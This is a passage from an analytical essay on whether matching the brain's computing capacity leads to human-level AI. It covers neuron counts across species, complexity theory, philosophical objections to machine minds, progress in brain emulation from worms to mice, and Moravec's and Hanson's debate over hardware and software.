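| Northern minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion | 54 billion |

An elephant's brain is heavier than a human's and has more neurons, but its cortex has only a third as many neurons as ours, despite weighing twice as much. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that the simplest explanation for human abilities is the number of neurons in our cortex.

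The researchers who counted the elephant's neurons think that numbers matter a great deal, which is a problem for anyone who cites the elephant as proof that organisation matters more. But counting only cortical neurons already involves a judgement about organisation, because it leaves out the cerebellum's neurons, the large majority, based on where they are and how they are connected.

Whales used to be the best evidence against the theory that cortical neurons explain cognition. Older studies used stereology, which means counting cells in a sample of thin slices and scaling up to the whole volume. They estimated 12.8 billion neurons in the cortex of a minke whale and more than 37 billion in a pilot whale's, over twice the human figure. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found only 3.2 billion in their minke whale and suspect that the earlier researchers sampled too little tissue. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez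 and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, had used whales to argue that neuron numbers are a poor guide to cognition, but they withdrew that argument after the new count.

The new evidence comes from half of one brain, and one of the researchers who produced it, Herculano-Houzel, is a leading advocate of the cortical-neuron theory. But her group had already predicted that whales would have only a few billion cortical neurons. The harder test is the pilot whale, whose cortex the group expects to contain about 3 billion neurons, less than a tenth of the old estimate.

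The human figures are uncertain too. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that the commonly cited 86 billion is an average from the brains of four men, and calculates that the data support only a range of 73 to 99 billion. A study of five women using the same method gave an average of 67 billion. The lightest of those five brains weighed 1,014 grams and had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest weighed 1,403 grams and had 63 billion. Estimates for the human cortex vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion. Even the lowest individual count, 7.2 billion, is above the elephant's 5.6 billion, so it is more certain that the human cortex has more neurons than the elephant's than how many more it has.

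Crows and parrots are better evidence that organisation matters. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400, so by Moravec's volume rule the raven should have about a twenty-fifth of the chimpanzee's computing power. Yet *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the two perform similarly on tests of both kinds of skill. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* says that birds in the crow family use tools, reason by analogy and have some insight into what other birds know.

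The bird equivalent of our six-layered cortex is the pallium, which groups neurons in dense clusters. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* describes a cell count which found that parrots and songbirds (which include crows) have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. According to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.26 in mammals. In the elephant, the ratio is about 0.02.

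The birds' densely packed neurons explain part of their success, which supports the view that the number of neurons matters. But density can't explain how a raven performs about as well as an ape on cognitive tests. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimate that great apes have 8 or 9 billion cortical neurons, and a raven's 15-gram brain has room for far fewer, even at twice the density. Either each raven neuron does more, or the tests miss much of what apes can do. *Crows Rival Monkeys* acknowledges that many of the birds' abilities could be specialised adaptations. Researchers have often tested each species on what it does in the wild, such as using tools or hiding food.

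### How well do numbers predict ability?

Several studies do find that larger brains or more neurons are associated with better performance. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* cites research in which the absolute size of a species' brain was strongly related to its self-control and to a combined score for general cognitive ability. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey by Sol and colleagues, which found that birds with more neurons in the pallium invent more new behaviours.

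The relationship between brain size and cognition in birds varies with the test and with how brain size is measured. In *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*, researchers tested 203 birds from 15 species. The species that were better at getting food out of puzzles had larger brains, but performance on tests of learning and self-control was unrelated to brain size. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that innovation in birds is related to brain size only after adjusting for body size, because ostriches and turkeys have large brains in absolute terms but poor cognitive skills.

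Body size makes all these comparisons harder to interpret. Caspar and colleagues calculate that it accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in forebrain neuron numbers among mammals and about 90 percent among primates. Some of a large animal's extra neurons may serve its larger body. Caspar and colleagues think that neuron numbers matter but are a noisy guide to cognition. They know of only one study, Sol's, that used measured neuron counts and allowed for how closely the species were related.

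Members of the same species have similar brain organisation, so comparing them should help, but those results are mixed too. Guppies bred for larger brains had more neurons and did better on cognitive tests. A study of mice found no such effect. Studies of people, which estimate neuron numbers indirectly, suggest a moderate effect that differs between men and women.

Even a perfect correlation between neuron numbers and ability across mammals wouldn't show that organisation is unimportant, because mammals inherited the same general plan for a cortex. Comparing them shows what happens when evolution adds neurons to a design that already works. A data centre didn't inherit that design, so we can't predict its abilities from the correlation in mammals. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises researchers for treating even animal species as if they differed mainly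 in computational capacity.

The animal evidence still partly supports Moravec. Our cortex has about twice as many neurons as a gorilla's, which is the number to expect in a primate brain of our size, according to Herculano-Houzel and colleagues. If human cognition evolved largely through the enlargement of an ape's brain design, then increasing scale may greatly improve cognition once the organisation is right. But humans also have language and thousands of years of accumulated culture, so we cannot attribute the whole difference between us and gorillas to the extra neurons.

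### How a hard problem uses up capacity

Complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how the work a problem takes grows with its size, explains why a lot of extra capacity may achieve very little. Suppose a panel has *n* switches and *n* lamps, and each switch flips some of the lamps between on and off. The aim is to find a set of switches that turns every lamp off.

The obvious method is to try every combination. Each switch can be pressed or left alone, so *n* switches have 2ⁿ combinations, and one extra switch doubles the work. A computer that tries a billion combinations per second gets through about 8.6 × 10¹³ in a day, which is enough for 46 switches. A computer a thousand times faster can handle 56, because a machine *k* times faster adds log₂ *k* switches, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10. If capacity grows exponentially, doubling every eighteen months, the largest panel that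 the computer can solve in a day grows only linearly, by one switch every eighteen months.

A better method avoids trying every combination. For each lamp, we know whether the number of pressed switches that affect it must be odd or even. This gives one equation per lamp, and a computer can solve the equations by eliminating one unknown at a time, as students do in school algebra. For *n* switches, this takes roughly *n*³ steps, so 100 switches take about a million. A desktop computer of the 1980s, running at 1 MIPS, would need about a second. Colossus 2 would need up to 14 years to try all the combinations, even if it could test one with every operation. With 110 switches, it would need up to 14,000 years, while the desktop using the better method would still take less than two seconds.

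For many puzzles that look almost as simple, nobody has found a shortcut that avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. There are also problems that no program can solve in general, on any computer. Walsh uses these facts to argue that exponential improvements in hardware cannot overcome computational complexity. He acknowledges that much of the theory concerns the worst case, while AI programs usually rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that work well enough in practice, but he adds that there are limits to how good those heuristics can be.

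This does not give humans an advantage over machines. Brains are also finite, and people can't search 2¹⁰⁰ combinations either. When someone plans a journey or proves a theorem, the problem must be easier than its worst case, or a good rule of thumb must work for it. Complexity theory therefore can't show that machines will fall short of humans, only that a machine may fall short if it relies on capacity instead of a good method.

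A small gain may also be worth having. In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a computer that examines every line of play must do about 35 times as much work to look one move further ahead. A thousandfold increase in speed adds only about two moves, one for each player. A better method that skips lines a sensible opponent would never allow can, in the best case, look twice as far ahead with the same work. Deep Blue's designers used better search methods as well as special chips, and the few extra moves were enough to beat Kasparov.

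### Matching the brain with less

If good organisation can make up for a lack of capacity, then equal capacity isn't strictly necessary for equal cognition either. A pocket calculator has much less capacity than any serious estimate for the brain, but it does long division better than any person because its circuits suit the task. Ravens suggest that something similar may be true of more interesting abilities.

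Moravec thought robots could improve on the brain's design. In his reply to Sandberg, he described the brain as "stuck with shallow masses of very slow components", which limit the methods it can use. A signal in the brain can pass through only a few hundred neurons in a second, whereas a processor can carry out billions of steps in sequence. He therefore expected methods more specialised than neural networks to work much better for robots.

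Vinge also mentioned a possibility he called far-fetched. A machine with less power than a brain might still be equivalent to a human if its builders accepted that it would be slow. At a thousandth of human speed, it would take almost three years to do a day's thinking. It couldn't drive a car or hold a conversation, but given enough memory it could eventually write the same proof as a human. Whether it matched human cognition would depend on how much time it was allowed. For example, it would need about nineteen years for the review that Carlsmith's *Nature* reviewer has a week to write.

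Capacity and software can therefore substitute for each other, at least over some range. Let *B* be the capacity that is enough with a program as efficient as the brain's own method, and let *E* be the efficiency of another program relative to that one. The capacity required is then

*C* = *B* / *E*

Suppose *B* is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle figure. To match human cognition, a program ten times as efficient as the brain would need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about the speed of an RTX 5090 graphics card at 32 bits. A program a thousand times less efficient than the brain would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the speed of a leading supercomputer. The capacity needed falls as programs become more efficient, and hardware parity is the capacity needed at the brain's own efficiency. Machines could therefore match human cognition before hardware parity if programmers find a more efficient method than the brain's, or long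 afterwards if they find only less efficient ones.

The curve can't continue forever in either direction. Even a very well-designed program needs enough memory to hold what a person knows, and must do some minimum amount of computation to use that knowledge in time. At the other end, no increase in speed would give the scrambled brain or the fast dog human cognition.

Vinge expected the first human-level machines to be well above the brain's capacity, because writing the software would involve many false starts and experiments. If *B* is 10¹⁵, Colossus 2 has nearly three million times the brain's capacity, so it could run a program almost three million times less efficient than the brain and still keep up with a person, provided that the program's relative inefficiency stayed the same as the problems got harder. If the program worked by trying every combination, the same surplus would let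 it handle only about 21 more switches.

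## Whether a computer can have the brain's organisation

A brain and a computer have different architectures. A brain has tens of billions of slow neurons that all work at once, and it stores much of what it learns in the connections between them. A computer has fewer, much faster processing units, which fetch their data from a separate memory. If this difference meant that no program could think as well as a person, the realisability premise would be false, and no amount of capacity would lead to cognitive parity.

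### What a universal machine can imitate

In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that can simulate any other computing machine. Given a description of the other machine and its current state, it works out what that machine would do next, records the new state and repeats. Modern computers can do the same if they have enough memory, which is why a laptop can run games written for a 1980s console with different chips.

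Imitation takes time and memory. Suppose a brain-like machine has 100,000 units that each update 1,000 times a second, all in parallel. An ordinary processor can update them one after another. If each update takes 20 instructions, the processor must run 2 billion instructions per second to keep up, which a desktop computer can do. A slower processor would get the same results later. The difference in architecture therefore adds overhead but doesn't by itself prevent a computer from having the same organisation as the brain-like machine.

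However, the overhead can be too large to be practical. To track *n* two-state quantum particles exactly, an ordinary computer generally has to store 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. So universality supports only the weak form of the realisability premise, that some sufficiently powerful computer could match human cognition. Even that support depends on a computer being able to calculate what a brain does.

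### Chalmers's emulation argument

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers gives the following reason to think that a computer can have the brain's organisation.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

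"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. Defeaters are events that stop people from using an ability they have, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a ban.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts and their interactions follow laws. Every organ other than the brain seems to be a machine in this sense. Someone who denies that the brain is a machine would probably have to hold that a non-physical mind intervenes in what neurons do, in a way that nobody could reproduce. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for this kind. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

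He supports the premise about emulation by arguing that a computer could simulate any machine's smallest physical parts as closely as we like, and that our ability to simulate biological systems keeps growing. The first argument supports emulation only in principle, because Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that no computer on Earth could simulate the brain molecule by molecule. A practical emulation has to leave out most of that detail, and experiments will have to show whether it can do so without losing the brain's abilities.

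A brain emulation would be an AI almost by definition. Chalmers defines an emulation as a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour. Anything that behaves approximately as a person does, at work and in conversation, will perform cognitive tasks about as well as a person.

The realisability premise requires only that emulation be possible. That possibility would prove that at least one suitable program exists, even if engineers first reached cognitive parity with a different one. Chalmers thought that finding the right algorithms was a bigger obstacle than hardware, and in 2010 he put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half.

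### Gödel's theorem and non-computable physics

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can equal a human mind, because of a theorem Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. Gödel showed how to construct, for any set of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for basic arithmetic, a statement *G* that is true exactly when those rules cannot prove it. If the rules are consistent, meaning that they never prove a contradiction, they cannot prove *G*, and so *G* is true. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that *G* is true, while a machine that follows the rules can never prove it. Since the same method works against any machine, he concluded that the mind is not a machine.

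But the mathematician knows that *G* is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent. The machine can also prove that *if* its rules are consistent, then *G* is true. To do better, she would have to show that a set of rules complicated enough to describe her own reasoning is consistent, and mathematicians make mistakes. Turing had made a related reply in 1950, accepting that every particular machine has limits but pointing out that nobody had proved that the human intellect has none. It is also hard to think of a job that a machine would do badly because it could not prove its own *G*.

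The physicist Roger Penrose used Lucas's argument to conclude that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can calculate. He expected a future theory of quantum gravity to describe it. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that the process happens in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells. In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the necessary quantum states would break down in less than a trillionth of a second, far too quickly to affect a neuron's firing. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions, but their own estimate was at most about a tenth of a millisecond, still shorter than a single spike.

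Chalmers replies that even if Penrose is right, the brain is still a mechanism, so engineers could build artificial systems that use the same quantum process. This preserves Chalmers's conclusion about AI but not the argument from hardware, because the new device would not be an ordinary computer, and making ordinary computers faster would not bring it any closer. If Penrose were right, the realisability premise would be false for every machine that this report compares with the brain. The reason to reject Penrose's claim is that physicists know of no such process, in the brain or anywhere else.

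### Whether a simulation understands

The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980 that a program could perform perfectly and still understand nothing. He imagined himself in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses the rules to match the shapes of the characters and pass back others, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that he would still not understand Chinese. He concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because a computer also manipulates symbols by following rules. He thought that even a program that simulated every neuron would not understand, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

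Many critics answer that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rule book, so that the whole system was inside his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Chalmers disagrees with Searle and thinks that a system which duplicated the brain's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, would have the important internal features of a mind.

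The argument from hardware doesn't depend on who is right, because cognitive parity is about performance, and Searle assumes that the room performs as well as a person. The comparison with a storm doesn't carry over to performance, because a simulated accountant produces real sums even though a simulated storm produces no real rain. Searle's objection matters much more to the question of whether an emulation would have experiences.

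### Bodies and practical skill

Unlike Searle, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that the machines would perform well. When he published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, most AI researchers were writing programs that applied explicit rules to stored facts. Dreyfus argued that skilled people rarely think this way. A learner may change gear at the speed the instructor named, but an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the feel of the road without consulting a rule. Dreyfus thought that such skills depend on having a body and on a background of practical sense that nobody can write out in full, because each fact would need further facts about when it applied.

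This was a good criticism of the programs of the time, but it doesn't show that computers in general lack practical skill. An artificial neural network follows rules for adding up its inputs, and nobody has to give it rules for driving. As Chalmers notes, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system of this kind. A brain emulation would follow rules about neurons, and the driver's skill would be in the pattern of connections between them.

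Later writers have emphasised the body more. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued around 1990 that a robot should keep checking the world through its sensors instead of reasoning from a detailed internal description. Bodies also help control movement. When a runner's foot lands badly, the springiness of her muscles and tendons starts to steady her before her brain can react. A model of her brain alone would leave out this effect.

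An emulation may therefore need a body, but engineers can give it a robotic or simulated one. It is less clear how much of human cognition requires a body. People who become paralysed as adults can still reason and talk, although they learned to do so with working bodies. The objection may add to what a modeller has to include, but it gives no reason to think that a computer can't include it.

### Continuous voltages and chemical signals

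A neuron's voltage varies smoothly, while a digital computer stores numbers to a limited number of digits. With enough digits, the rounding errors become smaller than the neuron's own random noise. For example, if the voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and noise blurs it by a tenth of a millivolt, 10 bits are enough to store the roughly 1,000 distinguishable levels. Small errors might still grow until the emulation chose different words from the original person. But noise would have the same effect on the person if she could live through the same minute twice, so the emulation only has to do something she might plausibly have done.

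Chemical signals are a bigger practical problem. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), even *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, has genes that encode more than 300 neuropeptides, drifting signalling molecules that can change how neurons behave for seconds or hours. In one experiment, researchers activated the worm's neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often didn't spread as expected from the wiring diagram, because some travelled outside the synapses.

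No existing simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Simulating them may take little compute, as Carlsmith expects, but researchers first have to find out where each molecule acts and what it does there.

### How far brain emulation has come

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. A simulation just has to produce the right outputs. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style well, but if asked about a childhood memory she had never written down, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The researchers scored existing brain models on ten measures, and none did well on all of them.

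Researchers published a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*'s nervous system in 1986. They traced its neurons by hand through printed electron-microscope images, and the project took about 15 years. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl, but its brain model sent signals to the body without receiving any back. In a 2024 model called BAAIWorm, signals travel in both directions. The model includes 136 neurons, a simulated body with 96 muscles and a simple watery environment, and the simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical signal much as a real one does.

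The BAAIWorm team checked five of its model neurons against electrical recordings from real ones, then adjusted the connection strengths until the network's activity patterns resembled those in living worms. The model reproduces one behaviour, while a real worm also learns, sleeps and searches for mates. An ordinary home computer is powerful enough to simulate all 302 neurons, so the shortage of computing power that Moravec blamed for early AI's failures can't be why the worm model is still incomplete.

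The fruit fly is the largest animal with a complete wiring diagram of its adult brain. The first complete map, published in 2024, covers 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses in a female. To make such a map, researchers set the brain in resin, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. In September 2026, a second team published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, which carries signals to and from the body. The map covers 166,700 neurons and took 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

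Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used the female's map to build a working model, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-tasting neurons, activity spread through the network to MN9, a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. The model also predicted which neurons in between would take part. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that the team tested predictions in live flies by activating the same neurons with light, and that some predictions were right and others wrong. This was a serious test because the model could have failed it, but it covered only feeding and grooming, a small part of what a fly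 does.

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body and released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and eats. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes a co-founder's claim that it was the first whole-brain emulation with a body to produce multiple behaviours. But The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had not released the link between brain and body. Without it, outsiders couldn't check how much of the behaviour came from the fly's wiring and how much from the engineers' work.

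Members of the public made their own demonstrations with the male fly's map that September, including one in which a fly appears to play the video game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not run from sensation through the brain to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said it was trained on a single song and couldn't play others. Other projects put so much trainable software around the wiring that the wiring hardly mattered.

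The best map of a mouse's brain, published by the MICrONS project in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. That volume contains about 120,000 neurons, roughly as many as a fly's whole brain, but ten times as many synapses (523 million). People have checked the mapping of only a small fraction of the neurons. The researchers had recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse was alive, so they can compare how a neuron behaves with how it is connected.

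Simulations of the mouse cortex are far larger than this map. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a 2025 simulation of nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 brain regions, run on the Fugaku supercomputer. The researchers used databases of cell types and of the connections between regions, because nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain. The simulation resembles mouse cortex in general but doesn't copy the connections that any particular mouse had learned.

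Other teams have reached the size of the human cortex. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reports that Germany's Jülich Research Centre showed its JUPITER supercomputer could run a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator of similar scale for the LineShine supercomputer. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an earlier program had already modelled a cat's visual cortex with 1.6 billion neurons, although the model ran hundreds of times slower than a real brain. Thomas Nowotny, a physicist at the University of Sussex, told *New Scientist* that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but "can't make simulations of the brain".

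| Project | Neurons | Source of the wiring | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | 136 of the worm's 302 | Map of the worm | Moves towards a chemical signal |
| Shiu and colleagues' fly model | More than 125,000 | Map of one fly | Predicts some feeding and grooming circuits |
| MICrONS | About 120,000 | Map of one piece of mouse cortex | Wiring and recorded activity from the same animal |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Nearly 10 million | Databases of cells and regions | A detailed model runs at this scale |
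| Jülich network on JUPITER | 20 billion | No map of a whole human cortex exists | A simpler model runs at human scale |

The projects with the most neurons have the least information about how a real brain connects them.

### Why a wiring diagram is not a working model

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect and how many synapses join them. According to Mineault, the diagram leaves out several things a simulation needs, including the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Electron microscopes also reveal little about which molecules are present, and researchers often miss the direct electrical connections between neurons. Even a perfect diagram shows the brain at only one moment, so it doesn't show how the connections change as the animal learns.

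Shiu and colleagues filled the gaps with simple assumptions. They gave every neuron the same threshold and timing, and assumed that a connection's strength was proportional to its number of synapses. Software predicted from the images whether each synapse excites or inhibits the next cell. The team chose one number by trial and error to set the overall strength of all the connections.

Such a crude model's ability to predict anything is impressive, and suggests that much of the fly brain's organisation is in its wiring. Mineault warns that learning plays a larger role in the mammalian cortex than in flies, whose wiring varies little between individuals. A human brain model with standard neurons and guessed connection strengths might therefore lose most of what the person had learned, even if every connection was in the right place.

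Recording a living brain can supply some, but often not all, of the missing numbers. Suppose neuron A connects to neuron C both directly and through neuron B. If C always fires after A, either route could be the strong one. An experimenter has to silence B to find out. Researchers have proposed doing experiments like this for every neuron in the worm, and they expect the work to take thousands of hours.

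No one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each cell. The best recordings of worms cover about half of their neurons. Researchers can also train an artificial network to predict the activity without modelling the biology. One team did this with recordings from 284 worms and could predict about 20 seconds ahead. They estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

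A model may not need every detail to be right, though nobody knows which errors are harmless. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections, and both still behave normally. This tolerance should make it easier to build a typical brain than to copy a particular one, and the realisability premise only requires a machine that thinks as well as some human does.

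### From flies to people

Brain mapping is quickly getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that new methods could map all 70 million neurons of a mouse in about five years for $100 million. That is roughly $1.40 per neuron, which would put a human map at about $120 billion. The essay's author expects the first human brain emulation within a few decades, but the mouse estimate is a projection and covers only the cost of mapping.

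Recording activity is harder to scale up because researchers have to measure a living brain while it works, without damaging it, whereas they can take years to photograph a dead one. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a scientific review whose authors consider measurement a tighter limit than computing power. They expect models of individual people to combine brain scans with detailed maps of small samples. A planned Stanford model of the human brain would learn from data collected over five years, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

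If researchers did obtain the data, the computing might be feasible. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each mouse neuron, using fairly simple neuron models. If human neurons need the same, a whole brain would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes. This speed is close to the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain's capacity, and the largest machines already exceed it. If models this simple are good enough, the strong form of the realisability premise is roughly true. If an emulation had to include the metabolism of every cell, a computer with only the brain's estimated capacity would need a more efficient method than copying the brain to match human cognition.

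## Whether more hardware leads to the right software

Even if some program would let a brain-scale computer match human cognition, researchers would still have to find it. If Moravec was right that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get better computers, anyone who can forecast the hardware can roughly forecast the software too.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

To defend this view, Moravec had to explain why AI had disappointed people while computers were improving so quickly. According to Moravec, general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program ran on about 1 MIPS throughout. In the 1950s, AI laboratories used some of the largest computers in the world. Later their funding fell and the number of research groups grew, so they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A machine that provided about 1 MIPS cost $100,000 in the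 early 1980s (a Digital Vax), $10,000 a few years later (a Sun-3 workstation), and $1,000 in 1990 (a basic personal computer).

After 1990, researchers no longer needed cheaper computers and began to buy faster ones. The power available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. Programs became able to read print, transcribe speech and steer vehicles across the country. In 1996, a theorem-proving program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

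Moravec's best comparison is chess, because computer companies had lent chess programmers their fastest machines since 1960. Chess programs kept improving while the rest of AI stagnated for decades. Over forty years, the number of move sequences they could examine rose ten-million-fold, though Moravec acknowledged that the programs also needed a handful of good ideas.

This history fits his claim but doesn't prove it. The fields with fast computers may also have had more money and better researchers, and the programs of the 1990s used newer algorithms as well as faster machines. Separating the effects of hardware and algorithms requires running old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware.

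The AI researcher Paul Christiano described such a test in a comment on Yudkowsky (2021), *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a critique of forecasts like Moravec's. The test compared Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a much later program. A competitor could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on computing if it had the later software, or well over 1,000 times less if it had later hardware. By this measure, hardware contributed more. But Christiano added that software looks far more important if the goal is to play at the 2015 level, because the old program could not make good use of so much extra computing power.

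Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that every algorithm benefits from more computing power within a certain range, and that the gains beyond it are small. A new algorithm extends the range. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, matched keywords to prepared replies, so a faster computer would only have delivered the same replies sooner. On this view, better hardware makes better software possible, but people still have to develop it.

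### Researchers or machines?

Hanson asked whose computers Moravec meant. If AI progress depends on the median researcher's machine, a government could speed it up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If progress depends on the fastest machine that anyone in AI can use, Moravec had to show that nobody had much more than 1 MIPS before 1990.

Moravec replied that, apart from a few fields such as chess, AI had never been able to afford supercomputers, most of which belonged to weapons laboratories and code breakers. Some of the field's founders also thought they didn't need them. As for the firings, he calculated that giving all the equipment to 1 percent of AI sites would increase each researcher's computing power a hundredfold, equal to about seven years of hardware progress at the rate of the time. But he expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90 percent.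 Hanson pointed out that a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers would still give each of them ten times as much, so by Moravec's reasoning AI would speed up despite the cut. Moravec conceded that in extreme cases other bottlenecks would limit progress.

He then proposed a simple model in which a researcher and a 100-MIPS workstation each cost $100,000 a year, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The table shows what happens when fewer researchers share a fixed computing budget of $100 million a year. The last column is the number of researchers multiplied by the number of years.

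| Researchers | Computing for each, per year | Year the hardware is ready | Years of research work by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 | 140 |

Firing 990 of the 1,000 researchers brings the hardware date forward by only six years, but the remaining ten must make every discovery with less than 1 percent of the labour. Moravec doubted that they could. He said that many contributions depend on luck, and that getting lucky takes enough attempts.

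The model undermines the idea that hardware alone sets the date, because it calculates when the hardware will be ready and assumes that a thousand researchers will have finished the software by then. Hanson said that a complete model would need a formula relating the rate of discovery to the number of researchers and the power of their machines. He noted that if adding workers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

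There is no agreed formula of this kind, but there is some evidence that computing power helps researchers find better algorithms. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances and ran small tests. They found that the largest advances needed a lot of computing to develop and check, and that researchers could not simply have scaled them up from small versions. If that pattern holds, a theorist with a slow computer could have had the right idea but been unable to confirm that it worked.

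### Knowledge and the bitter lesson

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had improved along with computers, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they obviously needed a lot of processing. These researchers had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. If progress on those problems was limited by knowledge, faster computers might not help much.

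Moravec thought these researchers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy the conscious surface of human thought. He believed that most of our intuition is unconscious and requires both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether acquiring that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec didn't answer directly, but said that computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances".

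Hanson asked a good question, because people can't type in that much knowledge. Someone typing 60 words a minute without a break would need more than 5,000 years to enter one terabyte. A machine has to learn most of that knowledge.

Moravec's 1998 paper already described learning replacing hand-designed methods as computers improved. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1992, learned to detect words from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

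The computer scientist Richard Sutton turned this pattern into a general rule in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he argued, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power, especially search and learning, eventually did much better. The lesson is bitter because it makes much of the researchers' ingenuity seem wasted.

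If Sutton is right, the discovery premise becomes easier to defend, because engineers need only a general learning method, enough computing power to run it and something for it to learn from. The computation then produces the detailed program, so engineers don't have to understand how people recognise a face or follow a conversation.

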